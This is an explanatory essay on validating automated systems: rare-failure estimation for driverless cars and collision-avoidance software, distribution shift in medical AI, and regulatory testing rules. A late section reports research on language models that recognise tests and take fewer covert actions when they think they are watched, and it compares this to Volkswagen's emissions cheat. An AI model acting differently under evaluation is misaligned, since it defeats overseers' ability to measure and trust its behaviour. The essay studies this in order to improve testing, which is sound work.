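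The estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test only if every situation that can cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the altered traffic. But a company runs the test once, so a small chance may not be enough. Suppose the car also crashes once in a million runs without a cut-in, because it misreads a shadow. Its true crash rate is then two in a million. Only 10,000 of the 20,000 test runs have no cut-in, so there is a 99 percent chance that the test includes no such crash and the engineers report half the true rate. In the other 1 percent of cases, the test includes a shadow crash with a weight of 2, which raises the estimate to about 50 times the true rate.

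### Traffic trained to be dangerous

Engineers rarely know in advance which manoeuvres will make a car crash. In the best-known driving experiment of this kind, Feng, Sun and colleagues (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023) trained a neural network to find them. The network controlled the simulated cars around the one under test. These cars mostly drove as people do in recordings of real traffic, but at selected moments the network could make one of them do something dangerous, with a probability it had learned.

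The small number of these moments matters because a run's weight is the product of one ratio for every decision by every surrounding car. If 1,000 decisions each changed the weight by 1 percent in the same direction, the weight would change by a factor of about 20,000, and a few runs would dominate the estimate. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) had therefore proposed making only sparse changes to natural traffic.

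The network learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on the related task of making the car crash as often as possible, because almost no moments of driving contain information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the uninformative moments from the training data, which in that task were 99.3 percent of all moments. Mcity, the University of Michigan's testing centre for automated cars, describes this as cutting the long stretches of normal behaviour and keeping moments such as another driver running a red light.

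In the basic simulation, a model car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed 1.58 times per 10 million runs in natural traffic and 3.21 times per 1,000 runs in the altered traffic, so a crash in the altered traffic had an average weight of about one in 20,000. After weighting, the crash rate agreed with the rate from 234 million runs in natural traffic. The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent:

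| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in altered traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

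The first row is consistent with the usual formula, $1.645^2 / (p \times 0.3^2)$, which gives 190 million runs at 90 percent confidence, including about 30 crashes. The 91,000 runs in altered traffic would contain about 290 crashes. The estimate needs more crashes there because their weights differ, so each one provides less information than a crash in natural traffic.

These counts leave out the simulations that trained the network, but the same trained traffic worked for a second model car, again with about a thousandfold reduction. That may not hold for every car. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) warns that testing becomes much less efficient when a car differs substantially from the one the designers had in mind.

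For the track tests, a real Lincoln with open-source driving software drove on an empty track while a computer fed it virtual traffic. These tests produced the largest reduction in the number of runs needed, from 25 million to 156. Their result is also the least well confirmed, because nobody can drive a real car through 25 million runs to check it. Feng and colleagues could check their simulated result against hundreds of millions of natural runs.

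Researchers have since used dense learning to improve cars as well as test them. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2026 article in *Nature Communications* on using dense learning to overcome stagnation in the cars' safety performance. A large supply of simulated near misses is useful for training, but a car trained on one simulator's dangerous encounters may learn that simulator's quirks. A good score in the same simulator would then be poor evidence of how safely the car drives on the road.

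### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

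The simulator moves the aircraft forward one second at a time. At each step, a search program chooses how the pilots fly when ACAS X is not instructing them, and receives the logarithm of that choice's probability as a reward. The program receives a bonus if the encounter ends in a near collision. Otherwise it loses points according to how far apart the aircraft stayed, which steers it towards closer misses. It records which choices led to high scores and tries them more often, while still sometimes trying choices it has rarely made.

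Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the near collision with the highest score is also the most probable one found. Suppose one near collision requires two unusual turns, each with a probability of 1 in 100, and another requires a single dive with a probability of 1 in a million. Their scores before the bonus are −9.2 and −13.8, so the two turns score higher. If the score did not depend on probability, the program might report only absurd cases, such as a pilot who suddenly dives at a passing aircraft.

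Lee and colleagues had ACAS X as compiled software and could not see its internal state, but their search only needed to control the simulator's random numbers and observe the result. It found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters between three. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so following the instruction brought them closer together.

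The searches with three aircraft exposed a more basic fault in how ACAS X coordinates aircraft. It decides which aircraft climb and which descend by exchanging messages between pairs. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and ended up with the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds real faults as well as oddities of the simulator.

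The method can also compare two systems by rewarding encounters in which one fails and the other does not. From 2,700 starting positions, Lee and colleagues found 28 paths on which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 on which only TCAS failed. A car company could compare each software release with the last one this way. Such a comparison might catch a change like the one in Waymo's August 2025 release, which made its cars pass stopped school buses, if the simulator included school buses and their flashing lights.

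### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

Lee and colleagues ran their 100 searches on encounters that were already likely to end badly, and the search made up to 2,000 attempts to cause a near collision in each. The 18 near collisions they found therefore don't measure how often ACAS X fails. Engineers estimated that separately, by simulating encounters without steering them towards failure. In the largest set, of 75 million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 3.6 of every 10,000, compared with 4.4 for TCAS.

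A single failure refutes a claim that a system never fails in a certain way, and a likely enough failure refutes the claim that the system is safe. A search that finds no failures proves much less. When Lee and colleagues searched for a near collision and found none, they could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed one. Showing that failures are rare enough requires an estimate of their rate, with its uncertainty.

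The same distinction applies to scenario-based testing, which many car developers use. As *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes it, this means testing a car in representative and dangerous situations instead of relying only on total mileage. Developers often generate the dangerous ones, because real ones are rare and expensive to collect. A car that passes 990 of 1,000 scenarios does not have a failure rate of 1 percent. If scenario $i$ occurs in a share $f_i$ of real trips and the car crashes in a share $c_i$ of its attempts at it, then the crash rate per trip is

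$$p = \sum_i f_i\, c_i$$

assuming that the scenarios don't overlap and cover everything that can happen. Ten failures in scenarios that occur once in a billion trips may matter less than one failure in a scenario that occurs every day.

None of these calculations uses an explanation of the car's decisions, but engineers may want one after they find a failure, to help them repair it. Eris and Wagner (2025), in *Revolutionizing Validation and Verification*, note that when a car swerves off the road in a test, its developers may spend days reading logs without knowing whether the fault lies in the hardware, the software or the simulator. They propose tools that would explain such failures to testers, but have not yet tested whether the tools save time.

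### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Importance sampling needs a way to produce failures. But extreme-value statistics, which studies the largest values in a sample, can sometimes estimate the chance of a failure that has never happened in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied it to language models, which may answer a few hundred queries in a test and then billions in use.

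A language model can give different answers to the same query, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the model has refused it every time so far. Jones and colleagues measured these probabilities and asked how the worst one grows with the number of queries. They found that it often followed a simple pattern:

$$-\ln p_{\text{worst}}(n) \approx c\, n^{-k}$$

They fitted $c$ and $k$ to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extended the curve. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million ($10^{-6}$) chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a chance of $10^{-2.67}$, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 a chance of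 one in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. But the average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been far off, although mostly where both the forecast and the true probability were tiny.

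The method did better at predicting how often a model would choose power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions, with an average error of 5 percentage points. The error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it does in more open-ended settings.

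These results support forecasts over a limited range. The largest experiments extrapolated to about a thousand times the size of the test, and the queries always came from the same source. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion is extrapolating to a million times the size of the test, and users may change their queries as they learn what works.

Small risks across many queries can also add up, even if no single query looks dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they tested 1,000 queries.

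Engineers could try the same approach with cars by measuring how close each simulated car came to crashing. It would work only for crashes that resemble near misses. A car that cannot detect wheelchairs might leave plenty of room around all other pedestrians, so the measurements would show no trend toward the failure.

### Checking the simulator

All these estimates depend on how often the simulator produces each situation. The studies of ACAS X used several sets of encounters, and the software did better than TCAS in every set, by 17 to 54 percent, which is good evidence for replacing TCAS. But the absolute rate of near-collisions depended heavily on which encounters the engineers chose to simulate. The same version of the software had a rate of 1.7 per 10,000 in one set and 187 per 10,000 in another.

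Lee and colleagues based their two-aircraft encounters on a statistical model of American radar records, but they assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed, which would make ACAS X look safer than it is. They also left out the early alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic, so the simulated pilots blundered into each other more often than real ones would. It is hard to say how far these errors cancel out.

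Engineers can check a simulator by reproducing a recorded encounter, letting the car's software drive through it, and seeing whether the simulated car brakes when the real one did. This becomes less informative once the simulated car moves differently from the real one, because the recording does not show how other drivers would have reacted. Engineers can also compare how often hard braking and narrow gaps occur in simulation and on the road. These events are common enough to count, but a simulator that matches their real frequency can still be wrong about crashes.

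Feng and colleagues compared the crash types, impact speeds and near misses in their altered traffic with those in their own simulation of natural traffic. They use "unbiased" to mean that the two give the same answer on average. This comparison supports their reweighting, but the claim that the simulated natural traffic matches real roads depends on the driving data used to build the simulation.

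The most direct check on a simulator is to use it to predict the number of crashes before launch, then compare the prediction with the number that happen on the road. This works best for frequent crashes, where simulation is least needed. Waymo's 183 injury crashes would be enough to show that a prediction of 300 was wrong. But its three serious crashes are compatible with any prediction from about 0.6 to 8.8, so two simulators could disagree more than tenfold about serious crashes and both pass.

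None of these methods can find failures in situations that the simulator leaves out. Importance sampling cannot reweight an event that never occurs, a stress test can search only the disturbances it is given, and an extrapolated curve describes only more cases of the same kind. Suppose a simulator correctly gives a rate of one crash per million trips for the situations it includes, but one trip in 100,000 involves something it lacks, and the car crashes on half of those trips. Those trips add five crashes per million, and running more simulations will not reveal them.

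Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator concentrated on two of the six layers engineers use to describe driving conditions: the shape of the road and the movement of other vehicles. The other four are traffic rules and road signs, temporary changes, the environment, and digital information. Waymo's recalls over stopped school buses, construction zones and flooded lanes concerned the first three of these four. A car with all three faults could have had a very low crash rate in that simulator.

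## When conditions of use differ from the test

A driving simulator with no school buses is an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases in a system's tests and the cases it meets in use. Usually the difference is less obvious. A clinic buys another camera, or a driverless-taxi company expands into a city with more cyclists, and an accurate test report no longer describes what the system does. The formulas for failure-free testing don't account for this, because they assume that the cases in use are drawn from the same pool as the test cases.

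### What can change

Let $X$ be the input, such as a photograph of an eye, and $Y$ the true answer, such as whether the patient has retinopathy. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, which gives the probability of each combination of input and answer. Researchers classify shifts by which part of this distribution changes.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the link between input and answer, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. For example, a clinic might start to screen older people, more of whom have cataracts that blur the photographs. Any given photograph still supports the same diagnosis, but the software now receives more blurred ones, which it may read badly.

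In prior probability shift, the condition becomes more or less common, but people with the condition look the same as before, as do people without it. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, but the proportion of referrals that are correct changes, as it would for IDx-DR in a clinic with little retinopathy. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes these two shifts as easier to handle than the general case. In practice they often occur together. A clinic with fewer cases may also have milder ones, which are harder to see, and then sensitivity changes too.

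In concept shift, the link between inputs and correct answers changes. One example is the cancer algorithm that kept giving more serious diagnoses after the toxic factory closed. A driverless car would face the same problem if a state changed its law on when to stop for a school bus, because the same camera image would call for a different action. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift, because no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the link. An old test doesn't help either, because some of its answers are now wrong.

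### Reweighting the test results

If only the inputs change, testers can sometimes calculate the new error rate without a new test. Let $e(x)$ be the system's error rate on cases of kind $x$. Its overall error rate in use is

$$R_{\text{use}} = \sum_x P_{\text{use}}(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x P_{\text{test}}(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{test}}(x)}\,e(x)$$

The fraction weights each kind of case by how much more common it is in use than in the test. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) derives this formula for covariate shift. Engineers use the same kind of ratio in importance sampling, where they deliberately make the frequency of cases in the test differ from that in use.

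Suppose eye-screening software makes errors on 1 percent of photographs from one camera and 20 percent of those from another. If 95 percent of the test photographs came from the first camera, the overall error rate in the test is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.95\%$$

With the same software, a clinic that uses the two cameras equally would have an error rate of 10.5 percent, more than five times as high. In the formula, each test photograph from the second camera gets a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10, and each from the first gets about 0.53.

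Large weights make the estimate less certain. In a test of 1,000 photographs, only 50 would come from the second camera. Ten errors in those 50 are compatible with a true error rate of about 10 to 33 percent, so the clinic's overall rate could be about 5.5 to 17 percent. The 950 photographs from the first camera hardly reduce this uncertainty.

If a clinic uses a third camera that was absent from the test, calculating that camera's weight would require dividing by zero. The test gives no information about it. If the new camera takes a tenth of the clinic's photographs, and the error rate on the rest is 1.95 percent, as in the test, the overall error rate is between 1.8 percent (if the software never fails on the new camera's photographs) and 11.8 percent (if it always fails). Testing more photographs from the other two cameras would not narrow that range. An engineer may have good reason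 to think that the new camera resembles an old one, but that judgement needs its own evidence.

Launching a system can also change the cases it has to handle. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* analyses shifts that occur when people change their behaviour in response to a model. Drivers who learn that a driverless car always gives way may cut in front of it more often, and recordings made before the launch will not show this change.

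### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days, so hospitals want early warning. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which Epic had developed and validated on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

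Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. About 88 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. In only 183 of the cases it caught had doctors not given antibiotics in time. A doctor would therefore have had to look into about 38 flagged patients to find one whom an alert might have helped.

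A common summary of such results is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

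Differences between patients explain only part of this gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Even a test on 405,000 encounters cannot correct for measuring the wrong outcome. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's score could rise because she had noticed the problem herself.

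*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's first model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Outsiders could not read it because Epic kept it secret, not because it was opaque in the way a neural network is, so readable models are vulnerable to changed conditions too.

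Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They chose the cut-off at each one that would catch 60 percent of the sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Cut-off score | Patients with sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
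|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's cut-off of 37 would probably miss many more cases than it expected. The model was better at telling patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but a smaller share of its warnings at MetroHealth were right because fewer of the patients there had sepsis.

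The figures leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count result at that point, since Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients were 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60 percent of the other 70 percent, it catches only 42 percent of the total. The share left out was about 10 percent at Emory, and Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and test blood. The speed of a hospital's laboratory can therefore affect how well the model protects its patients.

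### X-ray models that learned shortcuts

A machine-learning model trained to diagnose a disease may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that matches the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined this problem in models that diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Many developers had taken their X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources, even the style of lettering on the films, also separated the two groups.

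The researchers copied this practice by combining 408 X-rays from a collection taken largely from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 X-rays of uninfected patients from a single American hospital. They built a second dataset from two collections in the same region of Spain, then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on both. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that both networks had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the sources used in training. On images from the other dataset, the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.76, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Nine other network designs also did much worse on outside images.

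The outside test showed that the models failed, but not why. To find out, DeGrave and colleagues looked at heat maps, which often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. They also trained another kind of network to alter X-rays of uninfected patients until they resembled those of infected ones, and it often changed the same letters. They then swapped the letters between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell to less than a two-hundredth for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

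This inspection also showed that some shortcuts work at more than one hospital, which the outside test could have missed. The models used the position of the patient's shoulders in the picture, which differed between infected and uninfected patients in both datasets. A model can therefore pass a test at a new hospital partly for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients.

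Their study is good evidence for inspecting a model before anyone relies on it, but weaker evidence for giving doctors a reason with each diagnosis, since a doctor cannot run such experiments. Once an inspection leads researchers to suspect a shortcut, they can test for it directly. If a model relies on how patients stand or lie, it should be worse at telling infected from uninfected patients when they are all in the same position, and testers can measure how much worse.

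Better data can prevent some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect two of them, differences in sharpness and contrast. The networks detected both in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset without these two shortcuts may still have others, since one of those three was also a source for the Spanish dataset on which DeGrave and colleagues found other shortcuts. Collecting more X-rays does not necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. For example, more films from the same two sources would have the same lettering.

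### Models that tie on the test

Two models can do equally well on a test and behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace this to how developers train them. Training starts from partly random numbers, and many different sets of final weights fit the data about equally well. If developers judge the results only by a test on similar data, they cannot tell which set will work well under new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training process underspecified.

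Researchers trained ten models to detect retinopathy in eye photographs, using the same design and data for each and varying only the random starting numbers for the last stage of training. The models had similar AUCs on a standard test of 3,712 photographs. Their AUCs varied significantly more on 287 photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Smaller samples vary more by chance, but after allowing for this, the researchers found that chance would produce such a difference less than 1 percent of the time. Two of the models gave equally trustworthy probabilities on all four familiar types of camera, but the trustworthiness of their probabilities clearly differed on the fifth.

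A larger experiment used 50 copies of a network that classifies everyday photographs. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, their accuracy averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The two scores showed no clear correlation, so a developer could not have used the standard score to pick the most robust copy.

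Some of the ten models may handle the new camera well, and the developer needs only a test that can identify them. In the COVID-19 data, by contrast, a shortcut separated the training groups perfectly, and any good learner would tend to find it. To identify the models that work, D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests. Testers can compare results between groups of patients, use images from different equipment, or change one feature of an image that should not matter and see whether the output changes. These tests all work on an opaque model, but someone has to think of the camera, the group or the feature first.

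An approval can cover only the trained network that was tested. If a maker loses the network's weights and trains it again with the same code and photographs, the result is a new system. It will probably get the same score on the old test, but it may behave differently on equipment that the test left out.

### Testing again at each site

One way to limit distribution shift is to forbid use outside the tested conditions. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that a safety claim needs a stated "operational design domain", a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. She notes that most assessments of algorithms examine general properties without defining where the system will be used, and that general-purpose models have too many possible uses for anyone to realistically assess all their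 risks. Stated conditions protect people only if somebody enforces them. A clinic can check which camera it owns, but a car must be able to detect snow before its automatic fallback can respond.

Even within its stated conditions, a system may do better at one site than another, as the sepsis model did. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients, but hospitals often adopt such tools without doing so. A hospital can run a new model for a few months, recording its warnings without showing them to anyone, and compare them with what happened to the patients. This puts nobody at risk and uses the hospital's own equipment and laboratory. It does not replace a trial, because it cannot show how staff will respond to the warnings.

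Small sites may not have enough patients to test the software reliably. Suppose a clinic screens 2,000 people in a year and 100 of them have retinopathy. If the software finds 80 of the 100, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 71 to 87 percent. The clinic cannot tell whether the software is working as well as it did in the IDx-DR trial or missing twice as many patients. Several similar clinics could pool their results, but they would have to assume that their conditions are alike. Experts must also grade the photographs to check the software's results, and many clinics buy the software because they have no experts.

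### Monitoring when true outcomes arrive late

A test at each site covers only the conditions at the time. Afterwards a clinic can monitor the software's inputs and outputs, such as the share of unreadable photographs or the share of patients referred, but a change in these figures can have more than one cause. Suppose a network of clinics screens 10,000 people a month, of whom 1,000 have retinopathy, and a camera problem cuts the software's sensitivity from 87 to 77 percent. The share of patients referred falls by one percentage point. It would fall by the same amount if the software were working normally and the share of patients with the disease had dropped from 10 to about 8.7 percent.

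To distinguish the two, the clinics need true outcomes, which may take a year to get. The faulty software misses an extra 100 patients a month, so if the clinics wait for the next annual exams, it will have wrongly cleared 1,200 more people. Suppose instead that experts regrade the photographs of 500 randomly chosen patients each month. Over three months, about 150 of those patients would have the disease, and the experts should find that the software missed about 35 of them instead of the usual 20, a difference that chance would rarely produce. By then the software would have missed 300 extra patients instead of 1,200. Brant and colleagues' study in India shows that such regrading is possible on a large scale.

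A company that runs driverless cars learns about a serious crash almost at once, but such crashes are too rare to reveal a change quickly. The company therefore also has to watch more common events, such as hard braking or illegally passing school buses.

A system can also change the outcomes used to judge it. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis by criteria that include a test for infection and a course of antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so a patient who would otherwise not have met the definition counts as a correct prediction. Successful treatment can create the opposite bias. If a warning leads a doctor to prevent sepsis, the warning counts as a false alarm, much as intensive care made asthma look safe in the pneumonia records.

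Wong and colleagues checked for the first problem by comparing the rate of sepsis with earlier years and found no significant change. This is reassuring, although the hospitals had already been using the older model's alerts. A hospital could measure the bias directly by withholding a random sample of alerts, but some patients would then miss a warning that might save them. Wong and colleagues say they could not even run the two versions silently side by side, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

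### Rules for updates

If monitoring reveals a fault, the maker will want to change the software, and the earlier test results will then be for a version that clinics no longer use. American makers of medical devices have traditionally needed a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

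The maker of an eye-screening system might plan to add a second camera. Its protocol could require a test on 1,000 new patients from ordinary clinics, name the experts who will grade their images, and set a minimum sensitivity for each age group. The maker can release the updated software without another application only if it passes. This is much quicker than a fresh review for each update, and it makes the maker commit to a standard before it sees the results.

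A protocol can still be too weak. If a company is allowed to keep testing inadequate versions, one will eventually pass by luck, even with new patients each time. If it reuses the same patients, its developers will also gradually adjust the software to those cases. The experiments on underspecification suggest that the protocol should repeat the stress tests too, since retraining can change the software's behaviour on unusual equipment without changing its average score.

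Local adjustment makes it harder to say what a regulator is approving. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version of Epic's model as locally trained, so two hospitals that use it may be running different models. A regulator could approve the procedure for training and testing the model, but each hospital would then have to carry it out properly. A plan for software updates also can't cover every change outside the software. A new treatment, a new camera supplier or a new traffic law can make an unchanged system less safe, and the maker may learn of the change late.

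### Systems that respond to the test

Volkswagen deliberately made the test differ from the conditions of use, which in the earlier cases had happened by accident. Regulators measured the exhaust of its diesel cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in the cars monitored signs of such a test, including the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. When it detected a test, the car used its full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted this in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

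The laboratory test included no ordinary driving, so the reweighting formula would again require dividing by zero. A regulator who repeated the test 3,000 times without a failure could have claimed a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but only for cars in the laboratory. More tests of the same kind would have made that figure more precise without showing how much the cars polluted on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

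Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to behave differently under test, but a language model can come to do this without anyone intending it. Its training teaches it to respond to details of its situation, and a test often contains details that give it away, such as an invented company or a suspiciously easy chance to cheat. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent across 26 kinds of test.

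But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the task might be a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the change strengthened that idea and more common if it weakened it. Part of the improvement may therefore apply only to tests. As an extreme case, suppose a model recognises 90 percent of test tasks and takes covert actions only in the others. A measured rate of 0.4 percent would then correspond to 4 percent in real use, where nothing looks like a test. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero whatever it did in real use. Running ten times as many of the same tasks would not reveal the difference between its behaviour in tests and in use.

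Developers now report this problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document of test results it published with the model in February 2026, describes an early assessment by Apollo Research. Apollo found no serious misconduct, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's behaviour without substantial further experiments. Such mentions make good behaviour in a test weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, though they do not show that it would behave badly. A model that does not mention being tested may still have recognised the test, because written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced the answer.

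Testers can remove details that let a model recognise a test, for example by building tasks from records of real work, though they may not know which details matter. They can also suppress the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in some experiments the model then behaved worse. This method uses knowledge of the system's internals to improve a test, and it depends on having found the right activity to suppress.

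A more general method is to choose the cases after the system has acted. When Brant and colleagues drew their random sample of patients, the eye-screening software had already produced its results for those patients, so it could not have treated them differently. A company can audit a random sample of a language model's completed work in the same way, provided the model has no sign of which jobs the company will check. Such an audit measures behaviour in use directly, but users have already been exposed to any failures it finds.

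## What aviation requires besides tests

Auditing a system's finished work comes too late for a flight control computer, whose first serious failure may kill everyone on board. Aviation regulators therefore want strong evidence of safety before the computer carries passengers. Much of that evidence comes from engineers who can read the design. Defenders of opaque AI sometimes overlook this when they cite passengers' trust in computers they don't understand as proof that safety doesn't depend on understanding.

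### Where the one-in-a-billion target comes from

Regulators call a failure catastrophic if it would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. American and European guidance allows each kind of catastrophic failure an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from accident records. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic:

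$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The figure of 100 failures was an arbitrary round number. An airliner with 300 such failures could meet the target for each one and still have three times the intended accident rate. The target also varies between sources. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) applies the one in a billion to a whole ten-hour flight instead of to each hour, which is ten times as strict. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

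No maker can run an aircraft for the billions of hours needed to demonstrate the target failure rate before the aircraft enters service. For hardware, engineers measure how often each part breaks and calculate the rate for the whole system. They cannot do the same for software, because it does not wear out. As Butler and Finelli put it, a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Regulators therefore require more rigorous development for software whose faults could do more harm, instead of setting a failure rate for it.

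### From requirement to code

The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Engineers first work out the worst that a fault in the software could do, and this determines the software's level:

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Target for such failures, per flight hour | Objectives (with an independent check) | What the tests must exercise |
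|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | 71 (30) | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths | $10^{-7}$ | 69 (18) | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | $10^{-5}$ | 62 (5) | Every statement |

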